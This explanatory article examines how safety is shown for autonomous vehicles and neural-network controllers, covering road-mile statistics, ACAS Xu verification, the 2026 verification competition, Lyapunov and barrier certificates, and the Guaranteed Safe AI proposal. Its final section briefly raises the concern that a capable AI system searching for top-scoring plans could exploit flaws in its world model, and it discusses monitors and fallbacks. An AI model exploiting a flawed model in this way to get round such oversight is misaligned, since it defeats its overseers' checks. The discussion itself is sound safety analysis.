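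*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises the RAND calculation for ignoring everything about a car except its miles. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the author prefers to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. Often it adds little. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that an update has kept the death rate at 0.5 per 100 million miles, and fear a 5% chance that it has raised the rate to 5. After 16 million miles without a death, the chance of the bad case falls only to about

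$$\frac{0.05 \times e^{-0.8}}{0.05 \times e^{-0.8} + 0.95 \times e^{-0.08}} \approx 2.5\%$$

Most of their confidence still comes from the work they did before release.

### Failures that an average hides

A fleet can have low average injury and death rates and still have a recurring fault. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses injured nobody, so they don't appear in its injury figures. Even a fault that killed a child every 500 million miles would barely change the overall death rate, though it would be unacceptable if Waymo knew about it and could fix it.

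Families for Safe Streets, an American group that supports crash victims, has proposed a rule to deal with this. Automated vehicles would have to be ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any operational design domain (Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*). The second condition is sensible but difficult to test, because each domain needs its own miles. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time. Dividing Atlanta's miles into day and night, or wet and dry, would leave even less data for each condition.

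### Why aviation cannot use this method

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why testing can't show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. After any change to the software, the testers would have to decide whether to start again.

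Adding a backup program doesn't solve the problem. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates either.

Waymo's record is very small on this scale. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound would be about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, nearly 300 times the aviation limit.

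### Making rare events frequent

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods alongside road tests, and GlobalSpec's account of their report lists simulators and accelerated testing among them. A simulator can save miles by skipping the uneventful ones. Engineers make dangerous situations far more common than they are on real roads, count the crashes, and then correct for the exaggeration. This is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, then over $N$ simulated miles

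$$\text{crashes per mile} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{crashes}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Imagine that a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one real mile out of 100,000, and that engineers make it happen in every simulated mile. Each simulated crash then counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. If the car hits the pedestrian 20 times in 10,000 simulated miles, the estimate is

$$\frac{20}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

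or two such crashes per 100 million miles. On real roads, the fleet would need about a billion miles to have 20 of them.

The reduction in testing depends on assumptions that more simulation can't check. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the engineers think, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, however many simulations the engineers run. The simulator also has to reproduce what the sensors would detect, which is difficult when the car uses a learned system that may react to small details of an image. Simulated people must react to the car as real people would. And the engineers have to include every kind of situation that can cause a crash, because the estimate omits crashes from situations that never occur in the simulator.

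Waymo used a simpler version of the idea when it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many mistakes that kill people now. But the test included only crashes that human drivers had already had, so it could not reveal a new kind of crash, such as a robotaxi pulling over with someone trapped underneath.

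## Formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification covers every situation a controller might face within stated limits, while road tests and simulations only sample them. One of its most popular test cases is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn away from other aircraft. Researchers have proved many properties of the small neural networks trained for it. But when two researchers analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, they found encounters in which following the advice led to a near collision.

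### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to improve on the collision-avoidance equipment that all large airliners carry. Its designers computed the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's advice. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

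Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each of the five pieces of advice the system can give: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, or a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It picks one of the 45 networks according to its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possibilities). Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, which is very small by current standards.

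A network's scores vary smoothly between the table's entries, so its advice can be better than the table's, but it can also be wrong at a point nobody has tested. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed unchecked.

### How a proof about a network works

The neurons in these networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

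$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The graph of this function consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. If every neuron is fixed on one side of zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find the largest output it can produce. The problem is difficult because most neurons can be on either side, depending on the network's input.

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and the output

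$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and $y \leq 2$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on $x$. The two neurons can't both output 1, because $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

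Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ fixes this. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and $y = x \leq 1$. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is zero and $y = -x \leq 1$. Every input falls into one of these cases, so $y$ never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

The trouble is that each neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases. Two such neurons give up to four cases, ten give 1,024, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰. Clever programming can avoid most of these cases in practice, but probably not for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by building logic puzzles out of neurons. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then

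$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Enough of these pieces can represent any puzzle of a kind known as 3-SAT, so a tool that could quickly check every network could also quickly solve every such puzzle. No known method does that.

Modern tools put off splitting by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges, a technique called linear bound propagation. Between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

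$$y \leq \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ terms cancel, so the tool proves the property without splitting. In deeper networks the straight lines fit less well and the errors build up, so the tools still have to split, but much less often.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, the tool Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to be inconsistent at first, and fixes the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only after fixing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

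The researchers checked ten properties, some on many networks. The times in the table are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
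| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone | Proved on 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 |
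| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 | |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated on 1 | 11 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (a different network from property 6) | Proved on 1 | 5.5 |

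This was a large advance. In a separate test on eight simpler problems, the best of five existing solvers solved three within a four-hour limit, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

The violations had different causes. For property 2, the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong, and retraining a network to satisfy it might not have made the network safer. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network,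 after which any proofs about that network would have to be run again.

Rounding errors could also, in principle, have made Reluplex's proofs wrong. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

### Adding the motion of the aircraft

The properties in the table describe one run of one network. A real encounter can last minutes, with new advice every second, and safety depends on whether the aircraft miss each other. Bak and Tran analysed the whole control loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They defined a near collision as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards from it.

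They first divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier positions and kept only the ones where the system would have given the advice that led to the near collision. They repeated this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier positions remained, that group was unreachable. If they got back to a point where the aircraft were still more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range, they had found a path from a safe start to a near collision.

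To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This changes the system slightly, so they replayed the dangerous encounters on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks were unsafe. In one encounter, the system advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. More worryingly, in another encounter the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision. The intruder was then passing directly behind the drone, where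 the input for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. A tiny movement therefore caused the largest possible change in that input, which probably caused the switch.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, drones that follow advice instantly, and intruders that fly straight at constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so these assumptions make the failures more convincing. But the results don't show that replacing the table with networks caused the failures. The slow drone, for example, might have had the same problem with the original table.

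None of this contradicts the Reluplex proofs, which cover only particular situations. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is approaching at 960 or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet within

$$\frac{1{,}800}{980 + 960} \approx 0.93 \text{ seconds}$$

A strong turn of 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second would by then have moved the drone sideways by only about

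$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 980 \times 0.052 \times 0.93^2 \approx 22 \text{ feet}$$

Property 5 covers intruders 250 to 400 feet away at the same altitude, which is already a near collision, so the network can satisfy it perfectly while the aircraft still come far closer than 500 feet. Katz and colleagues chose their properties to check that the advice was sensible, and left for later work the question of whether it prevents collisions. Proving more properties of this kind would not have answered that question, because each piece of advice can look reasonable while the sequence leads to a collision.

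Bak and Tran also looked for conditions in which the system was safe, and proved that the version with rounded inputs avoids every near collision when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. But the drone's speeds in this proof are roughly 680 to 820 mph, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also relies on favourable assumptions, including that the intruder flies straight, so it does not cover one that turns. And the analysis checked for near collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks.

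Random simulation would have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at the same altitude and found about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million. The drone flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of those near collisions, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second. Another 150 million encounters, with the aircraft starting at different altitudes, produced only about seven near collisions.

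Working backwards is one way to cover the whole loop. Engineers can also look for a Lyapunov or barrier function, which covers all future steps with one mathematical condition, or add a run-time monitor that overrides dangerous advice.

### What the tools can do now

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. An annual competition tests them on a shared set of problems, each of which is to determine whether a given network has a given property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. The fastest tools solved many of the problems in about two seconds each, though they used graphics processors.

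In the main part of the competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The entrants voted on which problems to include, so the share solved isn't an estimate of how the tools would do on a car maker's networks.

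The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how much its input can vary. The competition's winner solved all 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although *Bounding the Black Box* gives a practical limit of a few thousand neurons. Those problems concern small changes to one photograph, which leave many neurons on the same side of zero. A property like number 7, which covers every direction, heading and speed, can be harder to verify on a network thousands of times smaller.

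Fewer tools analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls. Only four took part in a separate competition for such tools in 2026.

The verification tools themselves also make mistakes. The organisers counted incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, for eight of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Overall place | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 0 |
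| PyRAT | 3 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 |
| Act | 10 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 955 |

Some of these are less serious than they look. For instance, a late programming error in Agate spoiled the counterexamples it reported. The worst mistake for safety is to report a proof of a false property, which is also the hardest mistake to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is detected only if somebody finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore included some problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winner's one mistake was on a problem with a hidden counterexample.

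On other problem sets, a false proof could go unnoticed. Act reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, a type of image network, while the winner reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty tools. Act may be unusually good at this kind of network, or some of its proofs may be wrong.

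Two tools can share code, so running a second one isn't always an independent check. SuperSimple, for example, is built on the winner's software library. It would be better for each tool to write its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### The problem of specifying a pedestrian

Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because every input is a physical quantity. "Directly ahead" means an angle close to zero, and "near" means a distance below some number of feet. Nobody can define a pedestrian that precisely in terms of pixel values, so the property "if there is a pedestrian, the network reports one" has no formal meaning.

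This objection is correct and rules out a general proof that a perception network works. Supporters of verification can reply that narrower proofs are still useful. For example, one can leave out perception and verify only the controller, which receives a few measured quantities, as in ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran's method depends on having few inputs because it checks every combination of their rounded values. It would be impractical even for a 10-by-10 black-and-white image, which has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of pixel values.

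This approach works only if the controller's inputs are right. A proof that the 737 MAX's MCAS software followed its specification, for example, would have been valid but useless once a sensor gave a false reading. Engineers can allow for errors by proving that the controller is safe whenever the measured distance is, say, within 5% of the true one. They then have to rely on testing to show that the sensors and perception software stay within that margin.

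Engineers can also prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and check whether any change of up to, say, 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value can change the answer. Most of the image problems in the competition are robustness problems.

Robustness is worth having, because a detector that fails when a few pixels change slightly is clearly unsafe, but it is a weak substitute for correctness. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, yet it misses every pedestrian. A robustness proof for one photograph also doesn't cover images of other pedestrians in different positions and clothes. The changes that tools can handle are often very small. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements of about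 a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at motorway speed travels in less than a microsecond.

Even these limited proofs are hard to get for realistic tasks. The competition had 45 problems on recognising German traffic signs, with changes of 1 to 15 steps per colour value. No tool proved robustness in any of them, and the winner found a violation in 36. Networks trained to be robust do better but are less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, one such network classified 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would stay correct under changes of up to 2 steps. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

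A more ambitious approach brings physical quantities back into the problem. Researchers working on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera trained a second network to generate the camera's view, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this generator to the controller, so the combined network computes a steering command from only these four inputs. Engineers can then check a property such as "if the aircraft is left of the centre line, it steers right" for a whole range of positions. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems based on this system, although those problems tested only whether a simpler formula approximated the controller closely enough.

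The proof then depends on the generator, which is itself a learned network. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and two numbers are unlikely to capture all the ways rain, low sun and worn paint change the view of a taxiway. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but this tests the generator's accuracy without proving it.

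## Controllers trained together with a mathematical certificate

Bak and Tran had to trace encounters back one second at a time to find the near collisions in ACAS Xu. A certificate avoids this work. It is a function of the system's state, meaning the numbers (such as position and speed) that determine what the system does next. If the function meets certain conditions at every state in a region, the controller is stable or safe there for all future time. Researchers now often train a neural network controller and its certificate together so that they can prove the controller is stable or safe. These proofs have worked for small systems, and they apply to the real machine only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately.

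### Two kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, works like energy. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it must end up at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path to know that. For a controller that should bring a system to a target state $x^*$, engineers look for a function $V$ with

$$V(x^*) = 0, \quad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \frac{dV}{dt} < 0 \ \text{ at every other state}$$

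Take a system with a single state variable $x$ that changes at the rate $x' = ax + u$, where $u$ is the controller's action. If $a = 1$ and the controller does nothing, $x$ grows without limit. The controller $u = -2x$ turns the equation into $x' = -x$. With $V = x^2$,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x \cdot x' = -2x^2$$

which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the system is stable.

Now suppose that $a$ is really 2.5. The same controller gives $x' = 0.5x$, and the state doubles about every 1.4 seconds. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model no longer matches the machine. Engineers can guard against this by proving stability for a range of values of $a$. With $u = -2x$, $dV/dt = 2(a-2)x^2$, so the controller works for every $a$ below 2. The stronger controller $u = -3x$ works for every $a$ below 3.

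In a realistic system, $V$ usually falls only within some region, so engineers choose a contour of $V$ that lies entirely inside that region. The system can't move out across this contour, because $V$ would have to rise. Every path that starts inside the contour therefore leads to the target.

A barrier function $h$ deals with safety rather than stability. It is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the condition

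$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h \quad \text{wherever } h \geq 0$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as $h$ does and reaches zero at the boundary, so the system cannot leave.

For a car approaching a stopped lorry at speed $v$ and distance $d$, with maximum braking of 7 m/s², a suitable function is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7}$$

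$h$ is positive as long as the car can still stop. Under full braking $h$ stays constant, so a car in the safe region can always stay there by braking. At 30 m/s and 50 metres from the lorry, $h$ is about −14, and braking can no longer prevent a crash. Defining the safe region only as "not touching the lorry" would be useless, because it would include states from which a crash is unavoidable.

Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct a controller's actions while it is operating. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing to find a barrier function doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. The system may be safe for reasons that this kind of function can't express.

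### Learner and checker

$V = x^2$ is easy to guess for the one-variable example, but a function for a drone with ten or twelve state variables is too hard to guess, so researchers let a second neural network learn it. At each of a set of sample states, a penalty applies if $V$ is not positive or does not fall, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the total penalty. Training them together is easier than certifying a finished controller, because the controller can also change to suit the certificate.

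Low penalties at the samples don't show that the conditions hold at the states in between, so a checker then looks for a state that breaks them. In the method of Li and colleagues, the checker first runs a quick search that follows the network's gradients towards a violation. If that finds nothing, it tries to prove the conditions by bounding the networks' outputs and splitting the region into smaller boxes, as the ACAS Xu tools do. Any counterexample goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats.

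Suppose training on the one-variable system with $a = 1$ begins with the weak controller $u = -0.5x$. The checker returns $x = 1$, where $V$ rises at a rate of 1. Further training strengthens the controller until $V$ falls there. Any controller $u = -kx$ with $k$ above 1 also passes at every other state. In larger systems, correcting the controller at one state may make it fail at another, and the loop may never finish.

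The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends when fewer than 1% of samples violate the condition and the search has stopped finding new violations. The controller at that point is a sensible starting point for further training, but it has no proof, and the system might spend much of its time in the remaining 1%.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a separate checker. Its training method calculates the penalty over whole sets of states instead of single points and never underestimates a violation, so a penalty of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

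### A proof for a simulated drone

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) also builds the proof into training, for a simulated four-rotor drone with ten state variables. The certificate, a relative of the Lyapunov function, guarantees contraction, meaning that two copies of the drone that start in different states move closer together. If one copy follows a planned path exactly, the other converges to that path. A second network learns to measure the distance between the copies, and the proof shows that this distance shrinks by almost 10% per second.

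The certified region extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction. It includes speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis, roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees, and thrust up to a third above or below what is needed to hover. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. A naive check of the contraction condition would have needed more than $10^{30}$ calculations for each part of the region, but a mathematical shortcut reduced this to 1,024.

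The guarantee is narrower than the region suggests, because it applies only while the drone remains inside, and the proof does not show that it will. In the simulations some flights did leave, although the controller brought them back. The researchers give a simple condition that rules this out for starts close enough to the planned path. For a drone hovering level, the limit on tilt (0.39 radians) and the limits they set on the learned distance allow a starting error of only about

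$$\frac{0.39}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 centimetres if the whole error is in position. A more careful calculation could probably certify a larger one. The proof also sets no limit on the controller's commands, whereas real motors have limits. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

Ten variables is a lot for this field. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which allows for random disturbances, handles up to five variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges the certified region after training without retraining the networks, but leaves larger systems to later work. Some proofs are also further removed from a real machine. Ladner and colleagues report that one set of problems in the 2026 verification competition replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small network trained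 to imitate them.

### A certified controller that failed in the wind

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested their controllers on two real machines, a cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail (four state variables) and a drone in an indoor cage (twelve). They used a Lyapunov function to certify a simple linear controller and the region where it works. They then trained neural networks on that region and enlarged it step by step as long as the networks kept passing a check.

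Their statistical check simulated runs from random starting states, returned any failures to training, and passed a network only after enough runs without a failure. A pass meant, with 99% confidence, that the network would fail in at most 1% of such runs. About 460 clean runs are enough, since $0.99^{459} \approx 0.01$, but a 1% failure rate is far too high for an aircraft controller.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the certified one for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. If both figures are ratios of volume, as the researchers' setup implies, both regions grew by an average of about 57% in each direction, because the fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224 are both about 1.57. Networks trained by conventional reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour on average, all failed the check. They broke the safety limits in 3% to 20% of runs with the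 cart and 5% to 54% with the drone.

When the real cart started 10 centimetres off centre, the network trained with simulated noise settled it in about 1.2 seconds, and the linear controller took 19. On the real drone, with a powerful fan blowing, the linear controller failed even though it had a mathematical proof, while both neural networks, which had only statistical evidence, completed the course. Curcio and colleagues mainly blame the difference between the real drone and the controller's model. The controller $u = -2x$ fails for a similar reason when $a$ is 2.5.

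The proof was about a linear model without wind, while the networks had trained in a more realistic simulator, so this result doesn't make simulation better evidence than proof. The networks' statistical guarantee depended on that simulator as heavily as the proof depended on its model. Networks from the first stage of training had passed the same check on the smaller region, yet neither could complete the drone's course in another, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken them outside that region.

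A guarantee also applies only to the exact network that was certified. Engineers often shrink a network after training to fit it on a small computer, which changes the network's actions and so cancels the guarantee. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* by training very small networks from the start. The networks need at most 7.5 kilobytes of memory, and a cheap microcontroller runs each one in less than 0.3 milliseconds.

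### When nobody knows the equations

All these methods need equations for the machine's motion, or at least a simulator. If engineers have neither, they can measure how the machine responds. In the one-variable example, suppose that measurements put $a$ between 2.2 and 2.8. The controller $u = -2x$ fails for all of these values. With $u = -3x$,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2(a-3)x^2 \leq -0.4x^2$$

across the whole range, so engineers can prove stability without knowing $a$ exactly.

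*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) does this for systems with several variables. The method assumes that engineers can list every term that might appear in the equations, such as $x_1$ or $x_1x_2$, so that only the coefficients are unknown. The measurements must be varied enough to determine these coefficients and must include how fast each variable is changing. If the measurements contain errors, the engineers also need a limit on the total error, and the proof must hold for every set of coefficients that fits the data.

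They tried the method on two simulated systems with three state variables each. One was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, for which they used 300 measurements. The other was an iron ball held in the air by an electromagnet, for which they used 50. The ball's controller had to respect a voltage limit and keep the ball within 1.5 millimetres of a target gap of 7 millimetres from the magnet. A solver proved the Lyapunov conditions for both systems, except in a small zone around the target. There $V$ and its rate of change are both close to zero, and the solver's bounds are too coarse to determine their signs.

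Hu and colleagues use a separate argument for that zone, which requires an upper limit on how sharply the equations curve. They estimate this limit from the largest value at many sample points, so this part is not a strict proof. The argument would still hold if the curvature were eight times the estimate for the Lorenz system, but only about 1.5 times the estimate for the iron ball.

The assumption most likely to fail on a real vehicle is that the list of possible terms is complete. The effects of friction, worn tyres and gusts of wind may not fit any list that engineers write in advance, and a missing term makes the model wrong however many measurements they take. Samari and colleagues describe methods that work directly from the data without the equations, but these need assumptions too. For instance, engineers may assume a limit on how quickly the machine's behaviour can change between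 neighbouring states. A condition that holds with some margin at one measured state then also holds in a small area around it. Engineers cannot confirm from the data that the limit is high enough, although the data can show that it is too low.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a controller that fails a check may fix the fault but introduce new ones elsewhere. Blocking the last action before the crash is often too late, as it is for the car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 metres from the lorry. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the earlier mistake and changes as little as possible.

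One method uses controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. The method calculates every state the system could reach, step by step. If these states include an unsafe one, it looks for other actions that would avoid it. If none exists, it goes back a step and tries again. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for one set of actions that satisfies them all. The method then changes only the cells that need it. If the set of reachable states stops growing and contains nothing unsafe, the controller is safe for all future time. A Lyapunov or barrier function can support the same kind of conclusion, but this method uses neither.

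The main test simulated one car following another. Given only the requirement that the cars must not touch, the method repaired all five trained controllers in an average of 19 seconds. When it was also given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, repairs took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells, compared with 25 seconds and 97% for retraining with the same information. The repaired controllers are safe forever, provided that the car in front never changes speed. This is a major limitation because the main danger in real traffic is that the car in front will brake.

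Another controller, for a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, behaved safely in 1,000 random test runs but failed certification because of a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the violation could really happen, because their calculation overestimates what the car can reach. The test runs can't settle the question either, since by the $3/n$ rule 1,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Repairing the controller was easier than answering the question, because it meant changing only 39 cells and took 42 seconds.

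### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems in general. Dalrymple's co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, and Alessandro Abate, a co-author of both Kresse's and Samari's work. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or has at most a small probability of failing to. In the one-variable example, $x' = ax + u$ is the world model, "$x$ returns to zero" is the specification, and the calculation with $V$ is the proof.

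Critics object that nobody can write a world model good enough to trust. Engineers know the physics of a drone well, yet a proven guarantee for one still failed when it flew in front of a fan. A general AI system might give medical advice or design proteins, and its effects would depend on people, markets and living cells, which no equations of known accuracy describe. A capable system could also make the problem worse, because if it searches for the plan that scores best in the model, it will tend to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The specification is hard to write too, since "harm" is at least as difficult to define mathematically as a pedestrian in an image.

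Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. For example, it can allow for every value of $a$ up to 2.8, so that the proof holds whichever of those values is right. This works when engineers can set limits on the unknown values. For a model of a whole society, the limits might have to be so wide that no useful action could be proved safe.

Another reply is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and to switch to a safe fallback when they differ. With $a = 2.5$, a monitor would soon detect that $x$ was growing when it should have been shrinking. This only works if the harm develops more slowly than the monitor reacts and a fallback exists, and an AI system can't take back a dangerous protein design once it has released it. Supporters also argue that people can at least read and criticise an explicit world model, which they can't do with a network's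 weights. Together these replies make a good case for using the approach on power grids, factories or vehicles, where the physics is mostly known, but they are much less convincing for an AI system that can act anywhere.

Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop these ideas, at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In April 2025, nine research teams were starting work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

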